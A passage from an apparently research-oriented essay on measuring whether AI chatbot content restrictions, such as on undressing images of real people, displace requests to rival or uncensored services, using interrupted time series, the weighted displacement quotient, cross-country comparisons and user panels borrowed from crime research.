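Researchers would first scale the comparison requests so that both classes have the same average before the restriction. They would then subtract the comparison requests from the suppressed ones each week and fit

Dₜ = γ₀ + γ₁t + γ₂Xₜ + γ₃(t − c)Xₜ + eₜ

This is the standard interrupted time series equation, applied to the difference between the two classes, Dₜ. Xₜ switches from 0 to 1 in week c, when the restriction starts, and eₜ is the week's random variation. The baseline trend, γ₁, allows for a difference that was already growing or shrinking. The estimated effect in week t is the level change plus the trend change, γ₂ + γ₃(t − c).

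They would fit this equation separately for the chatbot and for each place people might go. Suppose the effect after ten weeks is 10,000 fewer requests a week on the chatbot, 1,000 more on the API and 2,000 more at rivals. The displacement ratio is then 3,000 / 10,000, or 0.3.

The equation assumes that, without the restriction, the gap would have kept changing in a straight line. Manca and colleagues found that, with 24 noisy data points, the usual check for diverging trends detected them only about a quarter of the time. They suggest fitting a trend that can curve, which worked well in long simulated series even when the two groups diverged irregularly.

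The choice of comparison can reverse the result. Lopez Bernal and colleagues examined road casualties around Birmingham after councils dimmed or switched off street lights. Night-time casualties fell, but so did daytime casualties on the same roads, so something other than the lighting was probably responsible. Comparing the area with a closely matched region did not reveal this, because that region did not share whatever had changed locally. The researchers recommend planning in advance to analyse the data both with and without a comparison, and giving both results equal prominence.

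### A simpler measure from crime research

Researchers who have only totals from before and after a restriction could use the weighted displacement quotient. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, developed it to study whether preventing burglary in one area moves it to another. The formula is

WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

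A is the number of crimes in the target area, B the number in the area where crime might move, and C the number in a comparison area. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after. If prevention worked in the target area, a negative result suggests displacement and a positive one suggests a spillover benefit. These signs are the reverse of the displacement ratio's. A result below −1 means the harm elsewhere outweighs the gain in the target area.

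Suppose the suppressed requests to the chatbot fall from 12,000 to 2,000 a week while those to a rival rise from 20,000 to 23,000. If comparison requests stay at 40,000, the quotient is −0.3. If they rise to 44,000, the same growth rate would have brought the rival's total to 22,000 anyway, and the quotient is only −0.09.

*Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement* (Cahill, 2011) applies the quotient to crime around public housing that American cities were rebuilding. The quotient needs little data, but Cahill treats it as a descriptive measure that can suggest displacement without giving its absolute size. It also doesn't account for earlier trends, and if the restriction barely worked, the denominator is close to zero and the result can be very large.

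Cahill looked for displaced crime in two rings around each site, one within 1,000 feet and the other from 1,000 to 2,000 feet. For an AI service, the rings could represent the effort a user needs to reach each alternative. The developer's other interfaces would be nearest, followed by well-known rivals, uncensored models hosted by someone else, and models that people install themselves.

### Restrictions in some countries only

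If a developer restricts an output only where it is illegal, as X did with newly generated images of real people, researchers can compare countries with and without the restriction. Lopez Bernal, Lu and colleagues (2017) made a similar comparison when they studied a health reform that applied only in England. They chose Scotland for comparison because its earlier figures were steadier than those for Wales, then repeated the analysis with Wales. If a developer extends a restriction to several countries on different dates, a similar change after each date would be stronger evidence.

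However, a new law may deter people from making the requests as well as prompt the service to restrict them, and a comparison with another country can't separate the two effects. Researchers could partly adjust for general changes in each country by using its photo-editing requests as a baseline, but this wouldn't account for fear of prosecution, which would affect only the suppressed class of requests.

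VPN use can make the displacement ratio look too low. Suppose the chatbot's records show 10,000 fewer requests a week from a country with the restriction. Of these, 5,000 have stopped, 3,000 have moved to rivals, and 2,000 still reach the chatbot through a VPN that makes them appear to come from the comparison country. The chatbot has lost 8,000 requests, so the displacement ratio is 3,000 / 8,000, or 0.375. But subtracting the comparison country's rise of 2,000 from the fall of 10,000 gives an apparent loss of 12,000 and a ratio of 0.25.

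Aubakirova and colleagues assigned users to countries by billing address, which would attribute the 2,000 requests to the correct location. This method doesn't work for users of a free service, and a company may pay for staff in several countries through one account.

### A rise too small to see

Even perfect records may not reveal displacement if people move to services that already handle many requests. Suppose the chatbot loses 10,000 requests a week and 30 per cent of them move to a group of services that handles two million a week. Those 3,000 requests add only 0.15 per cent to the group's total. If that total typically varies by five per cent, or 100,000 requests, from week to week, the increase will go unnoticed.

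More data barely helps, because even with a year of weekly figures on each side of the restriction, the margin of error for the change in average weekly requests is about 38,000, assuming that the weeks vary independently. An estimate of exactly zero would therefore be consistent with any displacement ratio between −3.8 and 3.8. Detecting the rise of 3,000 requests would take about 164 years of figures on each side. So a study that finds no significant rise at a large substitute provides almost no evidence against displacement, because it would probably have missed the rise even if all 10,000 requests had moved there.

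Total downloads of open models would be a worse measure of displacement because they are already so high. The roughly 1,500 open models in *The ATOM Report* (2026) had over three billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026, or about 24 million a week.

Researchers need to measure a narrower category of requests. If the services could identify requests to undress people, and these made up 20,000 of the two million requests, the same 3,000 extra requests would be a 15 per cent rise, three times the typical variation. But if the extra requests were spread evenly over 30 services of that size, each would see a rise of only 0.5 per cent.

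Criminologists face the same difficulty. *Measuring immediate spatial displacement* argues that researchers usually design studies to detect the main effect of a policing programme, so the studies are poorly suited to detecting displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises looking for displacement wherever there is a logical reason to expect it, even some distance away. For the chatbot, that could mean checking a specialist undressing website rather than all the big chatbots together.

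### Following people

The alternative is to recruit a panel of users before the restriction and record what each of them does afterwards. If 500 members had been asking the chatbot to undress people and 150 of them start using another service for it, then 30 per cent have moved, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The panel is far more informative about displacement than two million requests a week from users who aren't tracked.

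A panel would also show who gave up without looking for a substitute, who looked and failed, and how long the others took to find one. According to Commey, the time each group needs to find an adequate substitute is one of the main things to estimate before deciding whether to release a model. Panel members could also report whether they shared the images, which request counts can't show.

Some people would have tried another service even without the restriction, so the panel also needs a comparison group. Lopez Bernal and colleagues describe a study of what doctors prescribed after the painkiller zomepirac was withdrawn. Its comparison group was doctors who had never prescribed the drug. Here, the best comparison group would probably be people who made the same requests in countries without the restriction.

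The main difficulty is recruiting the right people. If one user in 1,000 makes requests that the service restricts, researchers would need 500,000 volunteers to find 500 such users, and anyone planning a crime would probably refuse to join or hide the relevant conversations. Recording what volunteers do is also difficult. *Beyond red teaming*, from New York University's CSMaP research centre, warns that browser tools are expensive to build, may distort the sample and miss nearly everything people do on phones. Researchers might do better to start by studying a restriction on something people will admit to wanting, such as erotic roleplay or help with security testing, though criminals may behave differently.

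### What each view predicts

If suppression reduces harm on other services too, requests for the suppressed outputs should fall relative to the comparison class at rivals and on uncensored models, as well as on the chatbot. Victim reports should also fall. The margin of error would need to be narrow enough to rule out a rise, since finding no significant change at a large rival would also be consistent with displacement.

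Suppression could displace some harm and still reduce the total, so a positive displacement ratio would not be enough to show that it backfires. Better evidence would be a rise in victim reports, relative to a country without the restriction, while total requests fall. If the panel's heaviest users also moved to uncensored models and then made or shared more images, that would explain the rise.

Researchers could test the view that content ranking is a poor guide to AI by applying the same design to two restrictions, one on an output people ask for, such as ransomware, and one on an output they receive without asking, such as flattery that encourages a bad decision. A clearly higher ratio for ransomware would support this view. If both ratios were close to zero or negative, the evidence from YouTube and Reddit would look more useful for AI than its critics expect.
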